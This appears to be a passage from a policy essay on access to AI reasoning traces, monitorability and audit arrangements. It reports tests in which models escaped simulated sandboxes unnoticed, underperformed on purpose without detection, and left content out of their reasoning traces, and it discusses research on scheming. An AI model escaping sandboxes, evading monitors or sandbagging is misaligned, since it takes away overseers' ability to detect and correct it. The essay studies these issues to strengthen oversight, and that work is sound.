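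But the developer's monitor can't replace the customer's. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what their agents do, because the reasoning is often the first sign that a process is going wrong. A hospital's engineers know which databases they must never overwrite, while a monitor at OpenAI may detect only that an agent is tidying up a table. The customer also has to explain any damage afterwards. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for tracing problems, and a log without the reasoning may not be enough to explain a failure.

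The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing from the user API during long simulated cyberattacks. The Stack doesn't give a cause, so the missing summaries can't be attributed to protection against copying. Still, a customer who relied on summaries to supervise a similar agent would have seen very little of its reasoning.

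凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another AISI test, in which a monitor checked agents' actions but not their reasoning. The agents tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its escape attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

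Several details make this result less alarming. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs ($0.36 \times 0.45$). It was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But a customer with no access to traces has to rely on much the same kind of monitor, and the comparison with earlier models suggests that such monitors are becoming less adequate.

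### Traces that explain less

If traces become uninformative, even the developer can't rely on them. Traces have already begun to become less informative, for reasons that have little to do with copying. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

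One such property is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous record of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave content out in normal use.

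OpenAI found a similar decline in Astra, which wrote short or nearly empty traces more often than its predecessor and included less evidence of its own misbehaviour. The model could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

Training causes at least part of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what it writes. The second finding is an argument against unrestricted distillation, because training on another model's text could make a student harder to monitor. The same risk applies to the leading developers, who also train on text that their own models have written.

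Defences against distillation could make the problem worse if developers trained models to write traces that resist it. A model that learned to write reasoning that teaches students little might also reveal little to monitors, since both depend on the trace laying out the real steps. Korbak, Carroll and Baker warn that direct training pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor, and OpenAI has committed to avoiding such pressure on its frontier reasoning models. If OpenAI keeps that commitment, it can't use the defence in the table's retraining row on those models.

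Training a model to keep its reasoning out of its final answers is a harder case. OpenAI trains its models to resist people who try to extract their reasoning. This training targets the final answer and not the reasoning trace, so in principle the trace can remain as accurate a record of the model's reasoning as before. But a model trained to withhold its reasoning from some readers might learn to withhold it from others. None of the published tests of extraction resistance measured whether this happens. Developers could check with little extra work by running their usual monitoring tests on the same model before and after the training.

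Outsiders can't easily settle disputes about what a company has done to its traces. According to TNW (2026), there were reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to improve its abilities. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". People on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper on monitoring traces. An independent party with access to the raw traces could have checked at least some of the facts.

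### Accounts for trusted testers

The simplest remedy is to verify researchers and switch off the defences on their accounts. Copiers would try to get such accounts, as they did with Anthropic's educational and security research programmes. A provider could limit the damage by tying each account to an institution and agreeing on a volume of requests in advance, since 200,000 requests are easier to supervise when they are part of a declared test.

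Verification tends to favour people the company already knows. An independent critic or a laboratory in Kenya might have trouble qualifying, while a large American university will not. Longpre and colleagues propose letting outside bodies vouch for testers, which would help because the company would no longer choose who examines it.

Verified testers should also get written notice of which defences are on and off. Sometimes they will need to test the model both without defences, to learn what skills it has, and with them, to learn what customers receive. However, giving notice requires the provider to know which accounts belong to auditors, so it could treat those accounts better than others. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen doing something similar, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

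An auditor could guard against this by also opening some ordinary accounts, with the provider's consent but without telling it which ones. With enough attempts, comparing the results would reveal special treatment. The provider would have to promise in advance not to punish the auditor for using several accounts.

### Full traces and work on site

Auditors need more traces to find rarer faults. By the same $3/p$ rule as before, an auditor looking for a fault that appears in 1% of traces needs 300 traces for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. For a fault that appears in one of every 100,000 traces, the auditor needs 300,000.

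Sharing 300 traces under a confidentiality agreement carries little risk because public datasets already offer more. A set of 300,000 would be worth stealing for someone trying to copy the model, so the auditor should search it on the developer's machines. Toner suggests this arrangement for sensitive information generally, with a neutral auditor working in the company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement.

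Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the case for evaluators who stay inside a company and have deep access over a long period. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks that a developer needs to establish four things:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Thorough tests found no tendency to do so.
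- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitors would have noticed if the model had reasoned about it.

An outsider with an API account can examine only the second, and not very well. Examining the others requires training records, internal logs and raw traces. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

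On-site access adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation, because the traces never leave the company. It does require space and staff time, and it can compromise the auditor's independence. Someone who spends a year inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, and a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from publishing bad news. The agreement should therefore protect trade secrets while leaving the auditor free to publish conclusions about safety.

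Customers need narrower access. If an agent causes serious damage, the provider could release the full trace of that session to the customer or an investigator. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as a separate part of oversight from audits before release and monitoring during use. A single trace would be nearly useless to someone trying to copy the model, but the provider would have to prevent people from staging incidents to collect more traces.

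### Sharing totals instead of transcripts

Researchers can study some questions about AI without seeing individual answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, which contradicted earlier research.

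Someone trying to copy the model could do very little with such percentages, so the risk of distillation is close to zero. The researchers were also free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people break its rules.

The method has limits that matter for safety. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed the categories that showed how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers each time, and these categories made up less than 5% of the total in each study, but they might be the ones a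 safety researcher most wanted to see. The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and Anthropic hasn't decided how far to expand it.

More importantly, totals describe how people use a model, and an auditor usually wants to know what the model can do or would do under pressure. Toner's distinction between kinds of disclosure is more useful for that. She would have companies give the government the test results that bear directly on national security, such as those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, let independent auditors examine commercially sensitive material on site, and publish the rest. She wants each company to disclose its reasons for believing that its precautions are adequate, and she also wants legal protection for employees who report risks. Companies could disclose most of this without exposing trade secrets if each kind of material went to the right audience.
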